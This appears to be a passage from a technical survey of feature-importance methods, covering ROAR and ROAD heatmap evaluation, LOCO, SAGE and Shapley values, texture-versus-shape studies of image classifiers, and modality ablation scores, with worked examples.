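If a heatmap method finds the informative pixels, removing them should sharply lower accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of heatmap methods on three image collections, removing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each altered dataset. For comparison, they removed random pixels and pixels chosen by a simple edge detector.

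The random removals show why retraining matters. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network classified 76.68% of the images correctly. Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the original network's unfamiliarity with such images, and a small part came from lost information.

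With retraining, removing the pixels ranked highest by three common heatmap methods reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did, for every percentage and all three collections. The three methods were plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each pixel, and two refinements, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy heatmaps, did far better than random selection.

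### The shape of the removed pixels

A retrained network can use the shape of the removed area as a clue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so ROAR replaces it with a uniform patch. The retrained network can infer the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good heatmap a bad score.

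Rong and colleagues reduce this leakage by filling the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the removed area harder to recognise. They found that retraining then hardly changed the results, so their method, ROAD (remove and debias), skips it and saves up to 99% of the computation. The filling method relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes ROAD as applicable only to images.

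The shape of the removed region affects accuracy after retraining, even when that shape reveals nothing about the class. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the area of bird photographs without using any heatmap. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. A rectangle may hide the whole bird, whereas a network can reconstruct much of an image from the pixels that scattered removal leaves behind.

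This favors any heatmap with large, compact areas. Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps of several methods. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. These two methods may therefore owe some of their success to the shape of their heatmaps.

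*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) concludes that established removal tests on real images suffer from either leakage or a mismatch between training and test images. It proposes training one network on images with areas removed at random, independently of the class and the heatmap method. Researchers can then use that network to test every method on images like those it was trained on.

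### The cost of retraining

LOCO requires training one extra network for each feature, and more if the analyst repeats the training to average out chance differences. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight heatmap methods at five percentages with three repetitions, which took 120 rounds of training. That was too much computation for ImageNet, so the comparison used the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

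*Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a shortcut called LazyVI. It removes a feature from the data and estimates how the trained network's weights would have to change to compensate. It first calculates how each prediction responds to a small change in each weight. It then uses ridge regression, which penalises large weight changes, to find the adjustment that best corrects the errors.

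In Model A of the running example, 2·X1 + 0·X2 + X3, replacing X1 with zero leaves an error of 2·X1 plus the noise. X2 is a copy of X1, so raising its weight from 0 to 2 removes everything but the noise. Apart from a small effect of the penalty, X1 therefore scores 0, the same as with full retraining.

According to *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025), LazyVI is as precise as LOCO in large samples but does not work for models without gradients, such as random forests. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) extends LazyVI to yes-or-no targets. Because LazyVI treats the network as linear in its weights, it should work best when retraining would change the weights only slightly.

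### A retrained network is a different network

Molnar's objection that LOCO describes the learning algorithm instead of one fixed model is strongest when the goal is to explain a network already in use. Model A relies on X1 for most of its accuracy, yet LOCO gives X1 a score of zero because a different model could use X2 instead. Retraining can also change how the model uses the remaining features. Rinaldo and colleagues note that the lasso may select a very different set of them when one feature is removed.

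Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Song and colleagues give a counterexample in which the inputs are two coin flips and the label always equals the first. A heatmap that always marks the first flip gets the best possible ROAR score, even if the network under study uses only the second. A good score therefore shows that the marked inputs contain information about the label, but not that the original network used that information.

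An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues created to justify retraining illustrates the disagreement. Only four of its 16 features contain the signal, but all 16 contain a shared source of noise about ten times as strong, and a linear model can use the other 12 to cancel it. Hooker and colleagues removed those 12 first, as the worst possible ranking would. The accuracy of a fixed linear model soon fell, whereas a retrained model lost no accuracy until the informative features were removed. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking. But the fixed model did depend on the 12 features, even though a new model could cancel the noise with the four informative ones alone.

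## Dividing the accuracy among features with Shapley values

In the earlier example of two fair coin flips, X1 and X2, the target is X1 XOR X2, which equals 1 when the flips differ. Together the flips add 50 percentage points of accuracy. Each flip scores 0 when the network is trained on it alone and 50 when it is left out, so neither method divides the 50 points between them.

Shapley values divide the gain in accuracy by adding the features one at a time and averaging what each feature adds over every possible order. Whichever flip comes first adds nothing, and the other adds 50 points. Each flip comes second in half of the orders, so each scores 25, and the scores add up to the full gain of 50.

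Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among players who cooperate in a game. For feature importance, the features are the players and the winnings are a measure of performance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) credits Kruskal (1987) and Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) with an early version, which divides the R² of a linear regression among its predictors.

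### The formula and its axioms

Let w(S) be the value of a set of features S, such as its predictive power, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i(w) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl( w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S) \bigr)$$

The difference in brackets is the change in accuracy when feature i is added to the set S. In a random order, feature i is equally likely to be in any position, so the sets of each possible size have a total weight of 1/d. The binomial coefficient is the number of sets of that size, which share the weight equally. With three features, the empty set has a weight of 1/3, each of the two sets containing one other feature has 1/6, and the set containing both others has 1/3.

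No other way of dividing the total satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
- Linearity: if one measure of value is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

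*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains linearity with a classifier and two sets of test data. If the value comes from the total cross-entropy loss, a feature's score on the pooled data is the sum of its scores on the two sets. If the value comes from the average loss, the pooled score is a weighted average of the two.

### Conditional and marginal SAGE

Covert and colleagues apply the formula to a network's model-based predictive power, $v_f$, and call the results SAGE values. These values add up to the network's total reduction in risk compared with always predicting its mean output. Each value is in the units of the loss, so a value of 2 under squared error means that adding the feature lowers the squared error by 2 on average over all orders of adding the features.

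In the running example, X1 and its copy X2 each have a predictive power of 4, and together they still have a power of 4. X1 adds 4 when it comes before X2 and nothing when it comes after, which averages to a SAGE value of 2. X2 also scores 2 for the same reason. X3 adds 1 to any set, so it scores 1. Models A and B get the same scores because this calculation fills in missing features only with values that fit the ones present, and both models make the same predictions on all such rows.

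This version is conditional SAGE. Marginal SAGE takes the missing values from other cases, regardless of the values of the features that are present. For model A, which computes 2·X1 + X3, X1 then adds 4 wherever it comes in the order, and X2 adds nothing. Model B computes X1 + X2 + X3. If it receives only X1, its average output is X1 instead of 2·X1, and its squared error falls from 6 to 3. Adding X2 lowers the error by 1 more. Each copy therefore adds 3 when it comes before the other and 1 when it comes after, an average of 2.

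| | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SAGE, models A and B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Marginal SAGE, model A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Marginal SAGE, model B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Every row sums to 5 because the sampling method doesn't affect the network's output when all features are present or its mean prediction when none are. But marginal sampling changes other properties, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Supplementary Materials for Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Conditional SAGE always gives exact copies equal scores, but marginal SAGE doesn't. If the network ignores a feature, marginal SAGE always gives it a score of zero, while conditional SAGE may give it credit. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of sampling agree only when the features are independent.

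The conditional SAGE value of an unused feature grows with its correlation with the features the network uses. Suppose X2 has variance 1 and a correlation of r with X1, instead of being an exact copy of it. Alone, X2 explains 4r² of the variance of Y, and it adds nothing once X1 is present. In model A, its conditional SAGE value is therefore 2r², and X1's is 4 − 2r². Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, simulated this model with a correlation of 0.8. The exact conditional scores were 2.72, 1.28 and 1, and the exact marginal scores were 4, 0 and 1. Gnasso's scores measure how well a set of features reproduces the model's own output, which is the same as predictive power for an ideal model under squared error.

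Gnasso concludes that the two versions measure different things and that neither is always better. Conditional SAGE measures the information that each input carries, while marginal SAGE measures how the network uses that input. If a network relies on postcodes that reveal race, race can score zero under marginal SAGE, which an auditor may find misleading. Marginal sampling also runs the network on impossible rows, and Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits such rows. The attack uses models that discriminate in real cases but behave differently on the artificial rows, so local explanations make them look fair.

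### Estimating the scores from random orders

With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, too many to evaluate one by one. Covert and colleagues sample random orders instead:

1. Compute the network's mean prediction over the dataset.
2. Draw a random case and a random order of the features. Record the loss of the mean prediction on this case.
3. Reveal the first feature's true value. Fill in the remaining features m times with sampled values, run the network on each completed input, and average the outputs.
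4. Compute the loss of this average and credit the feature with the fall in loss since the previous step.
5. Reveal the remaining features in order, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for each.
6. Return to step 2 with a new case and a new order. A feature's score is the average of its credits over all n rounds.

In one example round for model A, X1 = X2 = 1, X3 = −1 and there is no noise, so Y = 1. The mean prediction is 0, which gives a loss of 1. The order is X3, X1, X2, and m is large enough to make the averages exact. After X3, the average output is −1 and the loss rises to 4, so X3 gets a credit of −3. After X1, the output is 1 and the loss falls to 0, so X1 gets 4. X2 changes nothing, so it gets 0. The credits add up to 1, the total fall in loss.

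Permutation importance computes the loss of each prediction made with a wrong value, which doubles the scores in the running example. SAGE avoids the doubling by averaging the outputs before it computes the loss. Averaging m sampled outputs still inflates the squared error by the variance of the output over the missing values divided by m, so the bias is larger when m is small. Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the sampled outputs into two halves, averaging each half, and multiplying the errors of the two averages instead of squaring one error.

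Covert and colleagues stop the sampling when the largest standard error is small compared with the range of the scores:

$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}} < t \, \bigl( \max_i \hat{\phi}_i - \min_i \hat{\phi}_i \bigr)$$

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's credits, and t is a tolerance such as 0.01. With t = 0.01 and scores that range from 0 to 4, every standard error must fall below 0.04, so a feature whose credits have a standard deviation of 8 would need more than 40,000 rounds. The rule limits only the error from random sampling, not the error from a poor method of filling in missing values.

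Because Shapley values are linear, a SAGE value is the average over all cases of a local SHAP value computed for the loss. An analyst could therefore calculate SAGE values by explaining the loss on each case separately and averaging the explanations. Covert and colleagues found that this took roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as sampling cases and feature orders together. Random errors in separate cases largely cancel in the average, so making each local explanation accurate wastes computation. The comparison used tree-based models on three datasets and required every local explanation to converge. A looser requirement would have reduced the gap.

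### Scores as shares of information

For a classifier that outputs the true class probabilities, the predictive power of a set of features S under cross-entropy is the mutual information between S and the target Y. Adding feature i to S increases it by $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning feature i when the features in S are already known. Covert and colleagues show that the SAGE value of feature i is the average of this quantity over all orderings of the features, where S contains those that come before i.

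In the XOR example, a flip provides 0 bits when it comes first and 1 bit when it comes second, so each flip scores half a bit. The two scores add up to the 1 bit of uncertainty in the target. For an ideal regression model under squared error, a feature's score is the additional variance it explains, averaged over the orderings.

None of the amounts in this average can be negative, so a score of zero means that the feature adds no information to any set. With an imperfect network, a feature that adds information can still score zero, because gains in some orders can cancel losses in others. The interpretation also requires conditional sampling, because under marginal sampling, a network that is ideal with all its inputs may not make the best use of only some of them.

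### The 2020 experiments

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets in 2020. Only one of the models was a neural network, a small one with two hidden layers of 256 units that classified the MNIST digits. The others were tree-based models for bank marketing, bike rentals and credit quality, and a logistic regression for breast cancer subtypes. All the experiments used marginal sampling.

In the main test, the researchers drew random subsets of features, 1,500 for MNIST and 5,000 for each of the other datasets. They trained a new model on each subset and compared its performance with the sum of the original scores of the features in the subset. This test suits Shapley values because their sums are the best additive approximation to predictive power under a particular weighting of the subsets. The table shows the correlation between the summed scores and the performance of the new models.

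| | Bank | Bikes | Credit | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9815 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Permutation | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| Single-feature models | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| Ablation | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, but its lead on MNIST was only 0.0003 over single-feature models and 0.0013 over permutation importance. Permutation importance was slightly better on the credit data, and single-feature models were better on the breast cancer data. The test also makes methods look more alike than they are, because the subsets varied widely in size and larger subsets usually allow better predictions. Even a method that gave every feature the same positive score would probably do fairly well.

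A correlation of 0.4868 means that the summed scores account for only about 24% of the variation in performance on MNIST. Sums can fail when features share credit. In the running example, X1 and X3 have SAGE values of 2 and 1, which add up to 3, but their predictive power together is 5. The missing 2 is the credit given to X1's copy, which the model doesn't need when it has X1.

The difference between the methods was clearer when Covert and colleagues used the scores to select pixels. Networks retrained on the highest-scoring pixels were most accurate when the scores came from SAGE. Single-feature models were best at finding pixels that the network did not need. In the published conference reviews of the work, one reviewer praised the extensive experiments, another saw no significant improvement over permutation tests and SHAP, and a third found the empirical results insignificant.

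Covert and colleagues also used SAGE to find corrupted inputs. They altered the bank marketing test data by increasing the month by one, or by converting the length of a phone call from minutes to seconds or hours. Each change made the model less accurate. The month's SAGE value fell sharply after it was altered, and the change in call length was also visible in the SAGE values. Local SHAP values of the model's output would not measure this loss of accuracy, because they are calculated without the correct answers. SAGE requires those answers, so it can detect such a fault only once they are known.

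### How a duplicate changes the other scores

The division of credit depends on how the analyst lists the features. Suppose a database stores the second coin flip of the XOR example twice. X1 now adds 50 points unless it comes before both copies of X2, which happens in a third of the orders. Its score rises from 25 to about 33, and each copy of X2 scores about 8. Together, the copies score less than X2 did alone, although the available information and the best possible predictions have not changed.

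Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for any model with a duplicated feature. They imagine two auditors examining a network in which a sensitive feature has an exact copy that seems harmless. The auditor who counts the copy as a separate feature will get different scores from the one who does not.

Treating all copies as one feature solves the problem in this example, because X1 and the group then score 25 each. When features are only partly related, the analyst has to decide which ones to group together. Kumar and colleagues also discuss asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues designed to use causal knowledge. These values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so a copy that is an effect of X2 scores zero.

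Kumar and colleagues expect this method to return the other scores to their original values, but whether it does depends on which orders remain. If the copy only has to come after X2 and all remaining orders are equally likely, X1 still scores 33. If the copy always comes last, X1 and X2 each score 25 again. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

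### Objections to the axioms

Linearity is the most disputed axiom. Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games has little meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without linearity, one way to divide the total is to give every feature the same share unless it is a dummy. Under conditional sampling, each feature in the running example would score 5/3, although X3 adds exactly 1 to every set. Kumar and colleagues accept that a restriction like linearity is necessary for useful scores in additive models.

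Their objection is stronger for local attribution than for accuracy. A network's risk is an average over cases, so it is reasonable to require that a feature's score for all patients be the average of its scores for separate groups of patients. In another of their examples, a model multiplies independent features with mean zero, and each feature gets an equal share of a prediction even if one has a far larger value than the others. XOR is such a product if each coin flip is coded as −1 or 1. Dividing its accuracy equally makes sense, because neither flip is useful without the other.

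*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples of single predictions in which irrelevant features have nonzero Shapley values and relevant ones have values of zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the reply that attribution and feature selection may measure different things, but rejects it because the scores would still mislead people who use them to make decisions. If the model is ideal, conditional SAGE, which divides accuracy instead of a single prediction, can still give credit to a feature that adds nothing to the others, but it cannot give zero to one that adds something.

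### Ranking features and choosing a set

A feature with a high Shapley value may not belong in the best small set of features. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use simple counterexamples to argue that the axioms may work against the goals of feature selection. In the running example, conditional SAGE ranks X1 and X2 first, with scores of 2 each. If a hospital can keep only two measurements and chooses these, their combined predictive power is 4, whereas X1 and X3 together have a power of 5.

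Symmetry causes the bad choice by giving both copies the same score, when the best set needs only one of them. Covert and colleagues describe a weaker form of symmetry for methods that select a set. If two features are interchangeable and a best set contains one of them, replacing it with the other gives another best set. Selection methods also have a counterpart to the dummy axiom, but apparently not to efficiency or linearity, because these methods don't divide a total. SAGE chose MNIST pixels successfully, so ranking features can work in practice, but ranking doesn't guarantee the best set.

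Reyero Lobo and colleagues make a related objection. They require a feature to score zero exactly when it adds nothing to the others, and conditional SAGE doesn't meet this requirement. In their example of two features with a correlation of 0.6, the redundant one explains 36% of the variance when it is added first and none when it is added second, so it gets 18% of the credit. Someone looking for the causes of a disease could mistake the redundant feature for one of them.

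In data on bike rentals, conditional SAGE and single-feature scores gave credit to the year, while permutation importance, LOCO and marginal SAGE gave it almost none. The researchers argue that the year contributes nothing to these predictions. Since nobody knows the true model for real data, they also added an artificial feature that was correlated with the real ones but irrelevant to the target, and got similar results.

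Like ordinary shuffling, marginal SAGE meets their requirement when the model is ideal and no feature is an exact function of the others. Its name can therefore mislead, because marginal SAGE can identify features that matter given all the others, even though it ignores the relationships among features when it fills in missing values.

### Shapley values or LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO*, conclude that Shapley values are much more complicated than LOCO, take much more computation, and offer little beyond it. They show that, for ideal models under squared error, the Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of LOCO scores. Each score is the accuracy lost by leaving feature i out of a model trained on i and a subset S of the other features. Most of these smaller models predict poorly, and Verdinelli and Wasserman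 see no reason why a feature's importance should depend on them.

They also consider the scores hard to interpret. A LOCO score is the rise in risk from dropping one feature, but they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the score of another is ten times as important. SAGE values do have a definite meaning as average reductions in loss, but no decision about the network corresponds to averaging over all orders. In the running example, X1 receives exactly 40% of the total, yet a hospital manager who drops X1 loses none of the network's predictive power, because X2 replaces it completely.

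Defenders of Shapley values reply that LOCO loses the credit that related features share. Iooss and Prieur value Shapley scores for dividing a joint contribution among the features that produce it. Williamson and Feng note that two redundant predictors would both score zero under earlier measures but get equal positive Shapley values. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote and accept both statements, but doubt that sharing the credit solves the problem of correlation.

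Two of their examples use d features that are exact copies of one another, each with a variance of 1. In one example, only X1 appears in the formula for Y, with a coefficient of β. X1 scores zero under LOCO and β²/d under Shapley values, which is close to zero when d is large. In the other, every feature except X1 appears in the formula, but X1 still gets credit under Shapley values. With ten features and coefficients of 1, Y is nine times the shared value plus noise. The features together explain a variance of 81, so X1 gets a tenth of that, or 8.1. The published formula, γ²d² for coefficients of γ, gives 100, which seems to be a total for all the features instead of one feature's share.

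The examples are less damaging to Shapley values than they appear, because when all features are identical, anyone can rewrite the formula for Y in terms of X1 alone, and no data could show which version is right. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that the correct answer in such a case is a matter of opinion. They think the importance of a feature that perfectly duplicates the others cannot be estimated.

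They recommend their corrected form of LOCO, which adjusts each score for correlation. In four simulations with 1,000 cases each, the corrected score usually did better than the Shapley value by their standard, which counts any effect of correlation as a distortion. As the correlation increased, Shapley and uncorrected LOCO scores sometimes moved in opposite directions.

The computation required is a clearer disadvantage. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that the number of feature subsets needed for accurate Shapley values grows in proportion to the sample size, which can mean training thousands of models. SAGE avoids retraining by running one network on partly filled-in inputs, but its results then depend on how well the sampler fills in the missing features.

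LOCO is the more direct way to decide whether to drop one measurement, but conditional SAGE describes more fully how much of the network's accuracy comes from each input. In the running example, LOCO's scores of 0, 0 and 1 omit four fifths of the total, while conditional SAGE accounts for all of it.

### Separating interaction from dependence

A Shapley value combines two effects that stop contributions from adding up, and these effects can cancel. The flips in the XOR example contribute more together than separately because they interact, while X1 and X2 in the running example contribute less together because they carry the same information.

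Let Z, U and W be independent coin flips with values −1 and 1. One feature records Z and U, another records Z and W, and the target is Z + U·W. Either feature alone gives Z and explains a variance of 1. Together they explain the full variance of 2. Each feature therefore scores 1 when used alone, under LOCO and as a Shapley value. Two independent features with separate effects of variance 1 would get the same scores, even though the features here share Z and both are needed to determine U·W.

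The best additive model, which adds a function of one feature to a function of the other, separates the effects of interaction and dependence. It can use Z but not U·W, so it explains a variance of 1. The full model explains 1 more because it also uses the interaction. The two single-feature scores add up to 1 more than the additive model explains because the features are dependent and their scores overlap. König, Günther and von Luxburg proposed a way to split feature importance into each feature's contribution alone and the effects of interaction and dependence.

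Du, Roeder and Wasserman took another approach in 2025 with Disentangled Feature Importance. As Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe it, the method transforms the inputs into independent variables and computes each one's total Sobol index. Since independent variables share no information, their joint contribution can exceed the sum of their separate contributions only if they interact. But a transformed variable may not correspond to a single original feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that the method can inflate the scores of irrelevant features, and in their experiments it produced many false discoveries.

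The two versions of SAGE agree when the features are independent, so any difference between their exact scores must come from dependence. In Gnasso's 2026 simulation, the unused feature scored 1.28 with conditional sampling and 0 with marginal sampling. However, the two versions can also agree when features are dependent. In model B, X1 and X2 are identical, but both versions give each a score of 2.

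## Measuring the contribution of image properties, words and whole modalities

Single pixels and words are usually too small to score, so researchers often measure something larger, such as the texture of objects, the premise of an argument or a whole soundtrack. To score such a feature, they must define it, find an operation that removes it from the input, and check that the operation leaves everything else unchanged. The check is the hardest part because the properties of an image or text overlap. For some variables, such as a patient's age in an X-ray, no such operation exists, so researchers need other methods.

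### Setting texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture. They first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks' accuracy fell much further than people's. But the networks had not been trained on such images, so either the missing texture or the unfamiliar format could explain the fall.

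They therefore made images in which the two cues disagree:

1. Collect 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin. Use only images that all four test networks classify correctly.
2. Repaint the objects with style transfer, a technique that keeps the outlines of one image and adopts the surface patterns of another. One result is a cat with elephant skin.
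3. Show the 1,280 repainted images to people and to the networks, and record which of the 16 categories they choose.
4. Set aside the answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, count the share that match the shape.

The share was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

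When they trained a new ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, the share of shape answers rose to 81%. To check that repainting had removed the texture, they used a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's outline. Its top five predictions included the right class 70.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary images, but only 10.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on repainted ones. For ResNet-50, which uses the whole image, the same measure fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%, so the repainting had removed most of the local information and left much of the shape.

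### Removing one property at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) remove one property at a time from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy the network keeps. The share of shape answers does not measure a contribution to accuracy, because an image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct answer.

Burgert and colleagues also criticise the repainted images. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, and it covers the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. Participants in the earlier test answered by clicking on icons of objects, which may have favoured shape. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead.

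Applying a bilateral filter removes texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving strong edges. Cutting the image into a grid of patches and shuffling them removes shape. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disturbs the overall outline (global shape), and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object (local shape). Converting the image to greyscale removes colour.

They checked these operations on 800 images. Their texture measure combines local contrast with the proportion of fine detail, and their shape measure compares edges and brightness gradients with those of the original. A value of 1 means the operation preserved the property completely.

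| Operation | Target | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | Texture | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | Texture | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur | Texture | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Patch shuffling, 6-by-6 grid | Shape | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6-by-6 grid | Shape | 1.00 | 0.29 |

In the main experiment, 20 people and 12 networks sorted photographs into 16 categories. The next table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and three of the networks kept. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in their training, and CLIP was trained on images paired with captions.

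| Property removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the original photographs correctly. Removing texture lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and removing local shape lowered it by about 69. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

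Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

### Why the two tests disagree about texture

The cue-conflict test and suppression can give opposite results for the same network, because the first measures which property has more influence when texture and shape disagree, and the second measures how much accuracy the network loses when one is missing. Suppose a network gives each class 1.1 points if the texture matches and 1 point if the shape matches, and picks the class with the most points. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 1.1 points and "cat" gets 1, so the network chooses the class that matches the texture on every conflicting image. If texture is removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 1 point for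 shape and the other classes get none, so removing texture doesn't reduce accuracy.

The studies also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with the same statistics throughout as a texture, including a picture packed with bottles. Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of those bottles as local shape. They suggest that, in the earlier test, Geirhos and colleagues may have detected a reliance on local shape and called it a reliance on texture.

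The suppression test's comparison of texture and shape is less certain because the test removed more shape than texture. The bilateral filter left about half of the measured texture, whereas shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape. Accuracy might have fallen further if the filter had removed as much texture as shuffling removed shape. The box blur removes almost that much texture, but it also destroys most of the shape, so a fall in accuracy would be hard to attribute to either property.

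Shuffling also adds seams between the patches. The texture measure cannot detect them because its formula counts any increase in fine detail as 1. Burgert and colleagues tested the seams separately by drawing them on unshuffled images. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 6.9% after full shuffling. About half of the drop occurred without any shuffling, although the seams also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXtV2, a newer network, was much less sensitive to the seams, keeping 91.1% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 34.7% after shuffling.

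The results also depend on which images are tested. Burgert and colleagues mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and grouped the classes into 16 broad categories. The network kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture in that test, but an average of only 62% when they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Telling similar animals apart probably requires more surface detail than telling a dog from a truck. Local shape still mattered more than texture, since the network kept only 24% of its accuracy without it, and 88% of the classes followed the same order.

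The results therefore support a narrower claim than either paper's title. ResNet-50 tends to follow texture when texture and shape conflict, but on ordinary photographs, shuffling patches reduces its accuracy more than smoothing surfaces does.

### Parts of objects

A user may also want to score part of an object, such as a cat's ears. In *CTC*, Kalanovska, Luck and Hampson (2025) find such parts automatically with a modified version of the Segment Anything Model, which divides an image into regions. They then estimate each region's relevance to the classification by passing forward only some of the network's internal signals, scaled up to compensate for the missing ones.

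*Easy Interpretation of Image Classification Results with Feature-level Visualization* (Bhati, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary heatmap instead. It adds up the pixel scores within named regions, such as the eyes, ears and body, and normalises the totals so that users can compare them. Because the totals are calculated from the heatmap, they can't be more reliable than it is.

Both methods score predictions rather than accuracy, so the ears can get a high score even in a photograph that the network misclassifies. *Classifier-Based Evaluation of Image Feature Importance* (Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal, 2018) connects regions with accuracy by comparing a network's accuracy on whole images with its accuracy on images containing only the regions marked as important. It also accounts for the regions' size, since a method that marks the entire image would otherwise get a perfect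 result.

### Hiding parts of a text

Many language tasks combine several texts, so a researcher can hide one and see whether the model still succeeds. In SNLI, for example, hiding the premise still left about half of the usable information.

Hiding the question works in the same way. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test for vision-language models, deletes the question but keeps the image and the answer options. For yes-or-no items, it replaces the question with an instruction to answer yes or no. If a model still does well, the image or the options must reveal the answer. The paper also tests models with the text but not the image.

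Word order requires a different operation, because it is a property of the whole sentence. A researcher can shuffle the words within each sentence, so that "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" become indistinguishable. The words themselves stay the same, so the fall in accuracy measures how much the model gains from their order. But part of the fall may occur because the model wasn't trained on scrambled text, and retraining it on such text can rule this out.

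Hiding information can also reveal the answer, as the shape of the removed area can in ROAR. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests in which a model has to recognise that a question has no answer. In one test, the creators had masked parts of images to make questions unanswerable. The masks left visible marks, so a simple classifier that saw only the images could separate answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly. In another test, they had removed answer options, and a classifier that saw only the text was equally successful.

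### The perceptual score

A whole modality, such as images or sound, is easier to remove than texture because it usually enters the network as a separate input. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, apply permutation importance to the entire modality. In a question-answering task, for example, they shuffle the images among the questions. They then divide the fall in accuracy by a normalising factor Z:

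$$P(M) = \frac{\text{Acc}(\text{all inputs}) - \text{Acc}(M \text{ shuffled})}{Z}$$

For comparisons between tasks, Z is 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. This is the largest gain in accuracy that any model could make over that strategy. For comparisons between models on one task, Z is the model's own accuracy.

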